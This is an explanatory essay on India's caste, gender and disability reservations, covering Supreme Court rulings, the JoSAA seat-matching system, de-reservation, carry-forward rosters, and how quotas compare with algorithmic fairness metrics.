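In the example with three places, the SC woman with 85 now gets the open place guaranteed to a woman. The other open place goes to the man with 95, and the SC place goes to the SC man with 90. The general-category man with 92 gets no place under either procedure, because one of the two open places must go to a woman.

Sönmez and Yenmez prove that only this rule satisfies all four requirements, or axioms, that they derive from the court's judgments. The example shows what each axiom excludes.

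- *Non-wastefulness* excludes leaving a place empty while an eligible applicant has none.
- *Maximal accommodation of horizontal reservations* excludes giving both open places to men. The college must meet each minimum as far as the supply of applicants allows.
- *No justified envy* excludes selecting the woman with 80 over the woman with 85. A lower-scoring applicant may take a place from a higher-scoring one who is eligible for it only if this helps to meet a minimum, and either woman would do that equally well.
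- *Compliance with vertical reservations* excludes putting the SC woman in the SC place so that the general-category woman can take the women's open place. Someone entitled to an open place must get one, even if her entitlement comes from the women's guarantee, and leave the reserved place for another member of her category.

The last axiom extends *Indra Sawhney*, which protected SC members who won open places "on the basis of their own merit" but didn't say whether this included a woman who needed the women's guarantee to win one. *Saurav Yadav* held that it did. So although the court only recommended the two-step rule, no other rule meets the court's requirements, provided that nobody belongs to more than one horizontal group.

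The proof also shows that these four requirements are compatible, unlike the measures of fairness that conflict with one another, and that together they determine a single answer. It doesn't establish that the requirements are just. Someone who thinks women should have a set-aside instead of a minimum would reject the way the rule counts them, and the theorem doesn't address that objection.

### People who belong to two groups

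A disabled woman could count towards the women's minimum, the disability minimum or both. Economists call it *one-to-one* counting when each person fills only one guaranteed place, and *one-to-all* counting when each person counts towards every group they belong to. Indian law doesn't specify which to use.

*Minimalist Market Design* uses four applicants to illustrate the problem. Amita is a disabled woman with 100 marks, Bhaskar is a man without a disability with 90, Chandra is a woman without a disability with 80, and Debraj is a disabled man with 70. In the example, there are two open places, and at least one must go to a woman and at least one to a disabled person.

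Under one-to-all counting, Amita satisfies both minimums and Bhaskar takes the second place. Under one-to-one counting, the college needs a second person to fill the other guaranteed place. If Amita counts as disabled, Chandra gets in as a woman. If Amita counts as a woman, Debraj gets in as a disabled person. Both choices satisfy the guarantees, but the first is better on merit because Chandra has ten more marks than Debraj.

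A program that always filled the women's place first would choose Debraj. Reversing the order would solve the problem here but cause it if Chandra and Debraj exchanged marks. Sönmez and Yenmez therefore avoid a fixed order. Their program goes down the list by score and selects an applicant whenever adding her increases the number of guaranteed places that the people chosen so far could fill. It can move Amita from one guarantee to the other to make this work. Once it can fill no more guaranteed places, it fills the remaining places by score. Standard matching algorithms do this quickly even with many applicants.

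Under one-to-all counting, an applicant can lose a place because a stronger competitor withdraws. If Amita withdraws, the college needs both Chandra and Debraj to meet its minimums, so Bhaskar loses his place. Aygün and Turhan prove that overlaps of this kind can leave two colleges with no stable matching, which means that under any allocation, some applicant and college would both prefer each other to what they have.

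The difficulty disappears if one group lies entirely inside the other. The 4% reservation for disabled people, for example, includes 1% for people who are blind or have low vision. Aygün and Turhan's rule fills the smaller guarantee first and counts the people it selects towards the larger one. They prove that the best person it selects scores at least as high as the best person in any other selection that meets the guarantees, and that the same holds for the second best and so on.

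One-to-one counting requires more beneficiaries than one-to-all counting. With 100 places, one-to-all counting requires four disabled people, at least one of whom is blind or has low vision. One-to-one counting requires five, because the person who fills the 1% place no longer counts towards the 4%. Aygün and Turhan describe this as a trade-off between merit and affirmative action. Their result concerns minimums, so a college that uses one-to-all counting could still admit five or more disabled students if enough of them score well.

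The law describes the 1% for blindness as part of the 4% for disability, which strongly supports one-to-all counting in that case. The choice is much less clear for women and disabled people, because neither group contains the other. One-to-one counting is easier to compute and helps more people from the protected groups, but Bhaskar loses a place under it even though the college already has a woman and a disabled person. Odisha requires one-to-all counting. Many other authorities announce a separate number of places for each combination, such as "SC, women", which implies one-to-one counting. If an authority specifies neither method, the programmer's choice between them will determine how many disabled people a college must admit.

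### A national admissions system with reservations built in

India already applies these rules on a large scale through an automated system. Since 2015 the Joint Seat Allocation Authority (JoSAA) has run a single process to allocate places at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most sought-after engineering colleges, and other centrally funded technical institutions. *Joint Seat Allocation 2018*, a technical report by the system's designers, says the process then covered 100 institutions, about 39,000 places and more than a million candidates. The 2026 process began with 67,323 places, according to Careers360's *JoSAA Seat Matrix 2026* (2026). A separate Careers360 article (2026) puts the number of institutions at 138 and the previous year's total at 62,853 places.

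Hindustan Times' *JEE Advanced 2026* (2026) reports that 56,880 candidates passed the IITs' entrance examination in 2026, 4.6% more than in 2025, but only about one in three got a place.

The system described in *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019) uses *deferred acceptance*, a method that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each candidate submits one list of courses in order of preference, and each course ranks candidates by examination results. A computer then works through these steps:

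1. Every candidate applies to the first course on their list.
2. Each course provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected candidate applies to the next course on their list.
4. The courses compare the new applicants with those they have kept, and again keep only the best.
5. The process repeats until no rejected candidate has a course left to try.

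Every acceptance is provisional until the end, so a candidate who applies later can still displace a lower-ranked one. No candidate loses a place to someone with a worse rank for it, and each gets the best place possible under that condition. In the basic version of the method, candidates have no reason to misstate their preferences.

The designers added reservations by dividing each course into "virtual programs", one for each kind of place. An SC candidate lists civil engineering at IIT Kanpur once, and the computer turns this into two applications, first for an open place and then for an SC place. If both fail, it moves on to the candidate's next choice. Since SC candidates always try for an open place first, those with high enough ranks take open places and leave the SC places for others, as *Indra Sawhney* requires. If OBC places are left over, the computer makes them open places and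 runs the whole matching again.

A disabled OBC candidate made up to four applications for each course in 2018, in this order: open, open for disabled people, OBC, and OBC for disabled people. Because the ordinary open application came first, a disabled candidate who won an open place left the disability place for someone else, an effect the report doesn't discuss. The disability reservation therefore worked more like a vertical set-aside than the minimum guarantee that Sönmez and Yenmez describe.

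### Extra places for women

The system treated women differently. About 9% of undergraduates at institutions such as the IITs were women, and the authorities wanted at least 14% in 2018, rising to 20% by 2020, without taking places from men. The designers created extra places for courses with too few women. If a course had C places and f women the year before, the number of extra places, x, came from:

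f + x = 0.14(C + x)

With 100 places and eight women, x is 6/0.86, or seven after rounding up. The course would have 15 places for women only and 92 open to candidates of any sex, so at least 15 of the 107 students, or 14%, would be women.

Women applied for the women-only places first, so these places guaranteed a minimum number of women. Suppose a course had 86 mixed places and 14 for women, and women held the top 14 ranks. Those women would take the women-only places, leaving all 86 mixed places to the next candidates. If they had tried for mixed places first, they would have filled 14 of them, and 14 lower-ranked women would have taken the women-only places. For this reason, the designers insist that their scheme is not a reservation. In Indian legal terms, it resembles a horizontal reservation with enough extra places that men don't lose any.

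A simpler design, tested in simulations with data from 2017, gave men and women entirely separate places. Some women would have lost places they could have won on rank alone, because some courses had more highly ranked women than women's places. Women still get extra places, which made up 3,104 of the 67,323 places in 2026, according to Careers360.

### Results of the joint process

The main reported benefit of joint allocation is fewer empty places. Before 2015, the IITs and the other institutions made separate offers, so one candidate could hold two places and give one up after classes had begun. The IITs had 594 vacancies among 9,784 places in 2014 and 235 among 10,988 in 2017. The designers simulated the old process with the 2017 applications. They estimated that joint allocation had filled 629 IIT places that would otherwise have been empty and had given 3,672 candidates a course they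 preferred.

The other institutions gained less. Their vacancies rose from 5,596 in 2014 to 6,510 in 2017, partly because the number of places had grown. A special round after the main process reduced the 2017 figure to 2,680. They still hold such rounds, and registration for the latest opened in late July 2026 (Hindustan Times' *DASA & CSAB Special Counselling 2026* (2026)).

These figures show that a large matching program can apply caste quotas, disability quotas and places for women together while keeping the ranking within each group. They come from the system's own designers. The improvement comes from combining two admissions processes, so the figures are not evidence that reservations reduce vacancies or improve education.

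The method assumes that candidates care only about the course, not the kind of place they get. Aygün and Turhan doubt this. Some OBC candidates may prefer an open place at their second-choice college to an OBC place at their first, because they expect others to look down on students with reserved places. Others may prefer the reserved place because it comes with a scholarship or lower fees. Candidates can list only courses on the application form. A candidate who wants to avoid OBC places can hide her category, but then she can't get an OBC place if she fails to get an open one.

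## Minimum marks, unfilled places and shortfalls over time

A college can reserve 27 places for OBCs and find only 20 OBC applicants who meet its minimum mark. The other seven places may then stay empty, go to other applicants or be carried forward to a later year for the same group. The rules differ by group and between college places and government jobs. A higher minimum mark can leave more places unfilled, and the Supreme Court took three years to settle how colleges should set the minimum for OBCs.

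### JNU's moving minimum

In *Ashoka Kumar Thakur v. Union of India* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld the OBC quota in central colleges. Justice Bhandari, who was worried about standards, wrote that the OBC cutoff should be at most 10 marks out of 100 below the general cutoff, and that unfilled places should "revert to the general category". According to a later judgment on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, applicants then asked the court to order both. On 14 October 2008, the court set the maximum gap at 10% but did not define "cutoff". It also told colleges to try to fill vacant OBC places with other students by the end of the month.

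Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), a central university in Delhi, took "cut-off" to mean the score of the last person admitted to an open place. For two years it filled its open places first, then turned away OBC applicants who scored more than 10% below that mark. Many OBC places went to other applicants as a result. In a 2010 Delhi High Court judgment, Justice Endlaw recorded that the central government defended JNU's reading.

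*Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (Aygün and Turhan, 2021; last revised December 2026) gives an example of how this method can leave reserved places unfilled. A college has one open place and two OBC places, and sets the OBC minimum 10 marks below the open-place cutoff. A general-category applicant has 90 marks and two OBC applicants have 85 and 84. The general-category applicant takes the open place, the OBC minimum is 80, and all three get in. If another general-category applicant applies with 100 marks, she takes the open place, the OBC minimum rises to 90, and both OBC applicants become ineligible. The college then admits one student instead of three, unless it opens the two OBC places to others.

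In *P.V. Indiresan v. Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court held that "cutoff" meant the minimum mark a college announces in advance. If a college requires 50 marks from general-category applicants, it can require 45 from OBC applicants, and an OBC applicant with 45 is eligible regardless of how well others score. The court called JNU's procedure "arbitrary and discriminatory" because it measured applicants against a standard that did not exist when they applied. Governance Now's *OBC cut-off relaxation should not exceed 10 pc* (2011) reported that the judges did not change that year's completed admissions.

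An announced minimum can be far below the marks needed to win a place. In the 2025 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the minimum total was 74 out of 360 for the common list and 66 for OBCs, but many courses filled at far higher scores. JNU's method would have excluded many more OBC applicants there. Aygün and Turhan prove that when JNU's minimum is higher and both methods open unfilled OBC places to everyone at the end, the two methods fill the same number of places and JNU's selects students with equal or better scores. The court therefore gave up some selectivity in exchange for a rule that applicants could know beforehand.

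### Why a moving minimum can become circular

De-reservation, which opens unfilled OBC places to everyone, makes it harder to apply an OBC minimum mark that depends on the score of the last open admission. A converted place usually goes to someone who scored lower than the last person admitted to the original open places. If the college counts the new admission as the last open one, the OBC minimum falls, and an OBC applicant may become eligible for the place the college has just filled.

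Aygün and Turhan prove that this can leave a college with no lawful choice. Their example has one open place, one OBC place and a permitted gap of 10 marks. Two general-category applicants have 100 and 90 marks, and an OBC applicant has 89. The applicant with 100 gets the open place, which leaves four options for the other:

- The college gives it to the OBC applicant as a reserved place. The minimum is 90, so she is one mark short.
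- It converts the place and gives it to the applicant with 90. The lowest open score is now 90 and the OBC minimum 80, so the OBC applicant was entitled to the place.
- It converts the place and gives it to the OBC applicant. That passes over someone with a higher score in open competition.
- It leaves the place empty, which the duty to convert unfilled places forbids.

JNU avoided this circularity by counting only the original open places when it set the minimum. The applicant with 90 would get the converted place, and the minimum would stay at 90. But JNU's method could also, oddly, admit a rejected applicant because a stronger competitor applied. The newcomer would raise the OBC minimum, an OBC applicant would drop out, and the rejected applicant would get the converted place. The method used for joint engineering admissions cannot accommodate this, because a course never reconsiders a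 candidate it has rejected. Announcing the minimum in advance removes the problem.

### Who gets a converted place

*P.V. Indiresan* requires colleges to convert an OBC place once they run out of eligible OBC applicants. It does not specify whether to fill the converted place before or after the places reserved for other groups. Aygün and Turhan illustrate the difference with a college that has three open places, one SC place, one ST place and two OBC places. Only one OBC applicant meets the minimum, so the college converts one place.

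| Applicant | Score | Converted place filled last | Converted place filled with the open places |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | Open place | Open place |
| General | 99 | Open place | Open place |
| General | 98 | Open place | Open place |
| SC | 97 | SC place | Converted place |
| General | 96 | Converted place | Rejected |
| OBC | 85 | OBC place | OBC place |
| ST | 84 | ST place | ST place |
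| SC | 83 | Rejected | SC place |

Aygün and Turhan prove that filling converted places last gives the best selection by score for every set of applicants, among all the ways they consider of fitting those places into the sequence. They compare selections rank by rank, the top student with the top student and so on, and they recommend that colleges fill converted places last.

In the example, though, the better selection comes entirely from denying a place to an SC applicant. The SC applicant with 97 marks uses up the SC place, although she outscores the person who gets the converted place. The *Indra Sawhney* rule on open places was meant to prevent something very like this. The converted place was not yet open when the college filled the SC place, but only because the college chose to convert it late.

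Aygün and Turhan (2021), in *How to De-reserve Reserves*, had themselves proposed the opposite order, with converted places filled early. This keeps the lowest score in the open places above the lowest score in any reserved category, as the officials who ran engineering admissions wanted. Filling converted places last does not. In the table, it gives an open place to someone with 96 and the SC place to someone with 97. The joint system also fills converted places early, but by repeating the whole national matching. Aygün and Turhan found that this gives some applicants worse places than necessary and can reward those who misstate their preferences or hide their category. They suggested repeating only each college's own selection.

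The timing of a conversion can also matter to applicants, who need to know which places are available. In 2026 the Delhi High Court heard the case of Aditi Panwar, a doctor seeking a specialist training place in radiology at a hospital in Panchkula. The place was reserved for an OBC candidate, but she said none had qualified and it had been vacant for years. The court set aside an order that had opened the place to others after allocation began, according to Raw Law's *Delhi High Court Sets Aside Order De-Reserving Reserved DNB Seat*. Medical Dialogues' *NBE should de-reserve vacant reserved DNB seats before counselling* (2026) adds that the examining board should in future get the state's approval and convert such places before allocation starts. As with JNU, the judges wanted the rules fixed before anyone relied on them.

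### Posts that remain owed

Aygün and Turhan report that unfilled SC and ST places, unlike unfilled OBC college places, stay empty in both colleges and government offices. Unfilled OBC government jobs also stay empty. The government can advertise an empty post again the following year, but a college can't fill an empty place once the course has started. That may explain why the law treats OBC jobs differently from OBC college places, but it doesn't explain why SC college places stay empty.

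Article 16(4B) of the Constitution, added in 2000, lets the government carry unfilled reserved posts forward as a separate class of vacancies. For example, if a department advertises 100 posts and fills only nine of the 15 it reserves for SCs, it carries six forward. If it has another 100 new posts the next year, it reserves 21 for SCs, which is 15 of the new posts plus the six carried forward.

This can be written as a fairness constraint with a running balance. Let nₜ be the number of new posts in year t, α the group's share, Rₜ the number of posts reserved, Fₜ the number of those filled and Bₜ the shortfall at the end of the year. Then:

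Rₜ = αnₜ + Bₜ₋₁

Bₜ = Rₜ − Fₜ

The department must fill all Rₜ posts if there are enough eligible candidates. If it finds 18 in the second year and 18 in the third, the balance returns to zero:

| Year | New share | Carried forward | Reserved | Filled | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Over three years the department fills 45 reserved posts, which is 15% of 300. With a yearly target of 15 and no carry-forward, it would have filled 9, 15 and 15, for a total of 39.

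The running balance fits the idea of repair better than a yearly target does, because a shortfall in one year is still owed the next. It also stops an interview panel from rejecting SC candidates in order to free their posts for others. If unfilled posts went to other applicants, a panel that wanted to keep Dalits out could find every SC candidate unsuitable and give the posts to people it preferred. When the posts carry forward, rejecting SC candidates gains nothing for those people.

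Carrying posts forward can conflict with the 50% ceiling on reservations. An earlier version of the rule let the government give unfilled posts to other candidates and add the same number to the next quotas. In *T. Devadasan v. Union of India* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down that version after SCs and STs had received 29 of 45 posts in one year. Article 16(4B) reversed the result by excluding carried-forward posts from the ceiling.

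The present rule also leaves more posts for other applicants than the one in *Devadasan*. Since the six posts stay vacant, the department has 106 posts to fill in the second year, and 85 remain after it reserves 21, the same number as if there had been no shortfall. Under the older rule, it would have had 100 posts to fill and only 79 left after reserving 21. But under the present rule, the public has to manage with six fewer officials for a year.

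Under the Department of Personnel & Training's *Reservation for Economically Weaker Sections (EWSs) in direct recruitment in civil posts* (2019), departments may not carry an unfilled post in the EWS quota, which is reserved for the poor, forward to the next year. This fits Justice Bhat's view that the older quotas are reparative and the EWS quota is not. If the purpose is to help people who are poor now, a lack of poor candidates this year creates no obligation to next year's candidates. The treatment of OBCs is harder to fit into any theory, because the government still owes them unfilled jobs in later years but not unfilled college places.

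Even where the balance exists, it makes up for shortfalls imperfectly, because it adds nothing for the delay and the people who benefit are not those who missed out. *Affirmative Action's Connected Apportionments* (Evren and Khanna, 2023) quotes official guidance acknowledging that unlucky members of a category will have "lucky successors" who receive more than their due. That reasoning makes sense only if the claim belongs to the group and not to its individual members.

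A running balance records how many reserved posts an employer still has to fill, but it can grow for years if nobody finds or trains eligible candidates. Filling those posts takes further action, such as the special recruitment drive the government ordered in October 2008 for backlog posts reserved for SCs, STs and OBCs (listed in the National Commission for Scheduled Tribes' *DOPT Circulars*).

### How a roster turns percentages into posts

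Many offices hire only one or two people a year, and nobody can reserve 15% of one post. The government therefore uses a roster, a numbered list showing which category, if any, each successive post is reserved for. The central roster has 200 entries. Each department keeps its place in the roster from year to year, so if it stops at post 6 this year, it starts at post 7 the next.

Each new post adds 0.27 of a post to the OBCs' entitlement, 0.15 to the SCs', 0.10 to the EWS category's and 0.075 to the STs'. A category gets a post when its entitlement reaches the next whole number. For OBCs this first happens at post 4, because three posts give them 0.81 and four give them 1.08. If two categories reach a whole number at the same post, one of them gets a later post. For example, SCs are due their second post and STs their first at post 14, so STs get post 14 and SCs get post 15.

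This method rounds everyone's entitlement down, which hurts small categories most. Evren and Khanna checked, at each of the 200 posts, which of two categories had received a larger share of its eventual total. The unreserved category was almost always ahead of the Scheduled Tribes (ST) category. *Rosters and connected apportionments* (2025), a summary of the research, confirms that groups with smaller quotas wait longer.

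Evren and Khanna recommend a method that the American politician Daniel Webster devised for dividing seats in Congress among the states. Each post goes to the category with the largest value of α/(x + ½), where α is the category's share and x is the number of posts it already has. In effect, a category can receive its first post when it is owed about half of one.

| Category | Share | First reserved post, current roster | First reserved post, Webster's method |
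|---|---|---|---|
| OBC | 27% | 4 | 2 |
| SC | 15% | 7 | 3 |
| EWS | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| ST | 7.5% | 14 | 8 |

Webster's method spreads the posts as evenly as whole numbers allow and nearly eliminates the bias against small categories. But it would reserve two posts in an office of three, one for an OBC candidate and one for an SC candidate, which would exceed the 50% ceiling if the ceiling applied to each office separately. The current roster avoids this problem by assigning reserved posts later.

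In a small office, a group can wait decades for its first reserved post. For offices with 13 posts or fewer, the government uses a roster that lists categories in order, and each time someone leaves, the vacancy goes to the next category on the list. An office with six posts starts with one OBC post and five unreserved ones. The first replacement is reserved for an SC candidate and the eighth for an ST candidate. If each person stays for 30 years, someone leaves every five years on average, so the first post reserved for STs opens after about 40 years.

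### Departments or the whole university

Universities have many small departments, so the number of reserved posts depends heavily on whether each department keeps its own roster. Ten departments with separate rosters and six posts each would reserve ten posts in total for OBCs and none for SCs, STs or EWS candidates. If the university counted them as one list of 60, it would reserve 16 for OBCs, eight for SCs, four for STs and five for EWS candidates. SCs would get eight posts rather than nine, which is 15% of 60, because their ninth post falls at number 60, where an OBC post is also due, and moves to 61.

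*Affirmative Action's Cumulative Fractional Assignments* (Evren and Khanna, 2021) describes the dispute that followed from this arithmetic. In 2006 the University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian universities, told them to pool posts of the same rank across departments. The Allahabad High Court rejected this in April 2017 because professors of different subjects do not compete for the same posts, and because pooling could leave some departments with only reserved posts and others with none.

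Universities then began to advertise far fewer reserved posts. The government gave the Supreme Court these figures for 1,930 teaching posts at Banaras Hindu University:

| Unit | Unreserved | SC | ST | OBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole university | 1,188 | 289 | 143 | 310 |
| Each department | 1,562 | 119 | 29 | 220 |

Posts reserved for STs fell by 80%, those for SCs by 59% and those for OBCs by 29%, so the groups with the smallest quotas again lost the largest shares of their posts. Among 253 professorships, the number reserved for SCs and STs together fell from 56 to three.

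Teachers' unions protested, but the Supreme Court refused to overturn the ruling and asked how anyone could compare a professor of anatomy with a professor of geography. The government reversed the ruling by emergency decree in March 2019, just before it called a general election. Parliament passed the Central Educational Institutions (Reservation in Teachers' Cadre) Act that July, and the whole university has since been the unit for calculating reserved posts. PRS India, which tracks legislation, describes the court's reasoning and the new law in the same way.

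The High Court's worry had some basis. Universities go through their departments in alphabetical order when they apply a pooled roster. Suppose four departments have two, one, two and one vacancies every year, and every third post is reserved. The reserved posts are numbers 3 and 6, which always belong to the two departments with one vacancy, so those departments hire only for reserved posts and the other two hire only for unreserved ones.

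Evren and Khanna prove that no method can always keep both the departments and the university within one post of their proper shares. A small version of one of their examples shows why. Four departments have one post each, and half of all posts are reserved, so the university reserves the posts in departments A and B. The next year, only A and B have vacancies, one each. The university must leave both new posts unreserved so that each department has one reserved post out of two. The university then has two reserved posts out of six, when its share is three. It can't correct this by changing last year's posts, because people already hold them.

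If past years didn't count, the conflict would disappear, since it is always possible to satisfy both levels within a single year. But small rounding errors would build up over time. Evren and Khanna suggest giving each department a randomly chosen roster that keeps it within one post of its share. The departments' errors would mostly cancel out, so the university would probably be close to its share as well. Large errors would still be possible, and a university might struggle to convince a disappointed candidate that a roster picked at random by a computer was fair.

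### When a reservation should end

A running balance shows how much an employer owes this year, but not when reservations should stop. The Constitution sets an end date for reserved seats in legislatures, but reservations in jobs and colleges have never had a time limit. Article 334 originally ended the legislative reservations after ten years, in 1960. Parliament has extended the limit every decade since, most recently in 2019, and the seats for SCs and STs now expire in January 2030.

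Some judges have argued that reservations should not continue indefinitely in their present form. In *K.C. Vasanth Kumar v. State of Karnataka* (1985), Chief Justice Chandrachud suggested continuing the SC and ST reservations unchanged for at most another 15 years and then adding a means test. In the 2022 case on the EWS quota, Justice Bela Trivedi proposed a time limit like the one in Article 334. Justice Pardiwala wrote in the same case that Ambedkar had intended reservations to last only ten years. The original ten-year limit applied to legislative seats, not jobs, and Ambedkar's own 1947 draft would have protected its safeguards from any change for 25 years.

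A fixed end date is easy to understand and makes Parliament reconsider whether to continue the reservation. But a date cannot show whether the reason for a reservation still exists, and the history of Article 334 suggests that legislators will extend the date almost automatically. A test based on results would be more informative, though the right test depends on what the reservation is for.

If the aim is adequate representation, as in Article 16(4), a government could rerun each year's selection without the reservation to check whether it is still needed. Suppose SCs would win at least 15 of 100 posts on their scores alone for ten years in a row. They would no longer need a set-aside to reach 15%, and keeping it would give them about 28 posts, made up of the 15 reserved ones and about 13 of the other 85. If the rule were instead a guaranteed minimum of 15 posts, it would need no end date,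 because it would already have stopped affecting who got in.

The government would have to apply this test separately to each grade of post and each part of the group. SCs could hold 15% of all jobs in a university but very few professorships. A few castes might also win all the posts while others won none, and it would then make more sense to remove the successful castes from the list than to end the reservation for everyone. A 1993 law, which Parliament repealed in 2018, required the government to revise the central OBC list every ten years and remove classes that were no longer backward.

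If reservations exist to protect people from biased employers, the test for keeping them should be whether employers still discriminate. Researchers can check this by sending employers applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent caste and comparing the replies. Equal treatment over several years would be a reason to end the protection, although employers might behave differently without it.

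Repairing past harm is the hardest purpose to test. The running balance can't show when the harm has been repaired, because it starts from zero and counts only the reserved posts that the government has failed to fill. It reaches zero in any year when a department fills its quota, even if every senior official is still from a privileged caste. A government that wanted to make up for earlier exclusion would need an opening balance for the generations it kept out before reservations began, and would have to decide how many posts, if any, would be enough.

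## Where quotas and fairness metrics conflict

A college that reserves places will usually fail the standard fairness metrics. A college that selects on score alone will also fail them, usually in the other direction.

### Two selection rules for the same applicants

A hypothetical college has 100 places. Group A has 800 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified, meaning they would finish the degree. Group B, an excluded caste, has 200 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified. The college cannot tell who is qualified, so it relies on an entrance score.

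On score alone, the college selects 95 people from A, of whom 90 are qualified, and five from B, of whom four are qualified. If the law reserves 20 places for B, the 80 highest scorers, 76 from A and four from B, take the open places, and the next 20 people on B's list take the reserved ones. The college then selects 76 people from A, of whom 72 are qualified, and 24 from B, of whom 18 are qualified.

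| | Score alone: A | Score alone: B | Reservation: A | Reservation: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 95 | 5 | 76 | 24 |
| Selection rate | 11.9% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 22.5% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| Share of the qualified who miss out | 77.5% | 93.3% | 82.0% | 70.0% |
| Share of the unqualified who get in | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 94.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 75.0% |

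Both rules break demographic parity. On score alone, A's selection rate is nearly five times B's. Under the reservation, A's rate is 79% of B's, just below the 80% threshold of the American four-fifths rule. Both rules also break equal opportunity. A qualified person from A is more than three times as likely to be selected as one from B on score alone, while under the reservation a qualified person from B has the better chance, by five to three. Both rules break equalised odds too, since unqualified people from the two groups are also selected at different rates.

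The last row shows that, under both rules, a smaller share of B's successful applicants than of A's are qualified. B faces an easier test only under the reservation. On score alone, everyone faces the same cutoff, and the gap arises because more of A's successful applicants are far above it. Averages over everyone selected depend on how scores are spread within each group, so they are poor evidence of whether the college held people to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this problem "infra-marginality" in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

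Neither rule affects calibration, because the college has only changed what it does with the scores.

The college could also aim directly at one of the metrics. If the share of qualified people changes steadily as it moves places from A to B, the results are roughly these:

| Rule | From A | From B | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 95 | 5 | 94 |
| Equal opportunity | 84 | 16 | 92 |
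| Demographic parity | 80 | 20 | 91 |
| Reservation of 20 places | 76 | 24 | 90 |

### Why a reservation is not demographic parity

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) describes affirmative action in India and the United States as the largest practical implementation of demographic parity. The quota here resembles demographic parity because the share of places reserved for B, 20%, happens to equal B's share of the applicants.

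If 400 people from B applied instead of 200, demographic parity would give them 33 of the 100 places, but the reservation would stay at 20 because the law sets that number. The number need not match the group's share of the population either, as the OBC quota shows.

A reservation sets a minimum, and applicants from the group can also win open places, so B gets 24 places, 20 reserved and 4 open. If better schools let B's applicants win 30 of the 80 open places, B would have 50 in all. Demographic parity would require the college to cut that to 20, because it limits a group's share as well as guaranteeing it.

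A lender with no fixed number of loans to give can also achieve parity without helping anyone. Starting from the selection rates in the first table, it could cut A's rate to 2.5% and lend to 20 people from A and the same five from B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, treat it as a serious problem for theories that value equality for its own sake. A college that has to fill 20 reserved places cannot satisfy the rule this way.

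Quotas and fairness metrics also differ when the number of places changes. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that standard methods for making a program fair ignore how many people it will select. In tests on a widely used set of American census records, group differences varied widely as the selection threshold moved. A program tuned to equalise rates between groups for 100 places may therefore fail to do so for 80, whereas a 20% reservation would still apply, setting aside 16 places instead of 20.

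### What the impossibility results mean for quotas

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated scores almost never give equal error rates when groups succeed at different rates. The same applicants can illustrate a related result about decisions, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Suppose the college selected 20% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 90% of those it selected from each group were qualified. It would take 80 qualified and about nine unqualified applicants from A, and 12 qualified and one or two unqualified applicants from B. But A has 400 unqualified applicants and B has 140, so the college would admit about 2.2% of the unqualified applicants from A and only about 1% from B.

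The general relation is:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of a group that is qualified, v is the share of its selected members who are qualified, s is the share of its qualified members who are selected, and f is the share of its unqualified members who are selected. If both groups have the same v and s, they can have the same f only if they also have the same p, unless the college selects no unqualified people. In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for A and 3/7 for B.

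The conflict remains even if fairness only has to be approximate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal success rates. The theorem also applies to scores from human judges, such as an interview panel.

A reservation is not one of the conflicting conditions, so the theorems are not an argument against quotas. The college can fill 20 places from B if enough members of B are eligible, whatever share of B is qualified. But the theorems do imply that critics can nearly always find a metric by which the college is biased, with or without a reservation. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they do not recommend how to resolve the conflict.

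Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that the theorems only confirm that the world is already unjust. They reject the popular reading that the theorems prove fairness impossible. The college controls its own decisions, but decades of decisions by other people produced the gap in qualification rates between A (50%) and B (30%). No selection rule, including a reservation, can remove every resulting disparity at once. A reservation gives B more places this year, but next year's applicants will still come from the same schools.

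### Metrics that preserve past injustice

Equal opportunity and calibration both assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian questioned this in 2016 by separating what a decision-maker wants to know, such as ability, from what it can observe, such as marks. One possible assumption is that marks measure ability accurately. Another is that the groups are equally able and any difference in their marks comes from faulty measurement.

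On the second assumption, half of B's applicants are really qualified, as in A. B then has 100 qualified applicants instead of 60, and equal opportunity would give it 20 of the 100 places, the same number as demographic parity. Much of the disagreement over which metric to use is therefore about whether the 30% is correct.

A third possibility, probably the most common view among supporters of reservations, is that B's applicants really are less well prepared because the state gave them worse schools. The 30% figure would then be accurate but unjust. Someone who believes this can support a reservation without claiming that the examination was inaccurate.

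Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divide fairness metrics into those that preserve bias and those that transform it. According to a summary by HeiCAD, a research centre in Düsseldorf, a metric is bias-preserving if a program that predicted every recorded outcome without error would always satisfy it. Such a program would select only qualified people, and if it drew 100 of the 460 by lot, about 87 would come from A and 13 from B. This result satisfies equal opportunity, which therefore preserves bias, but not demographic parity, which transforms it. A reservation also changes the result. The same program would fill the 80 open places with about 70 people from A and ten from B, and the 20 reserved places would raise B's total to about 30.

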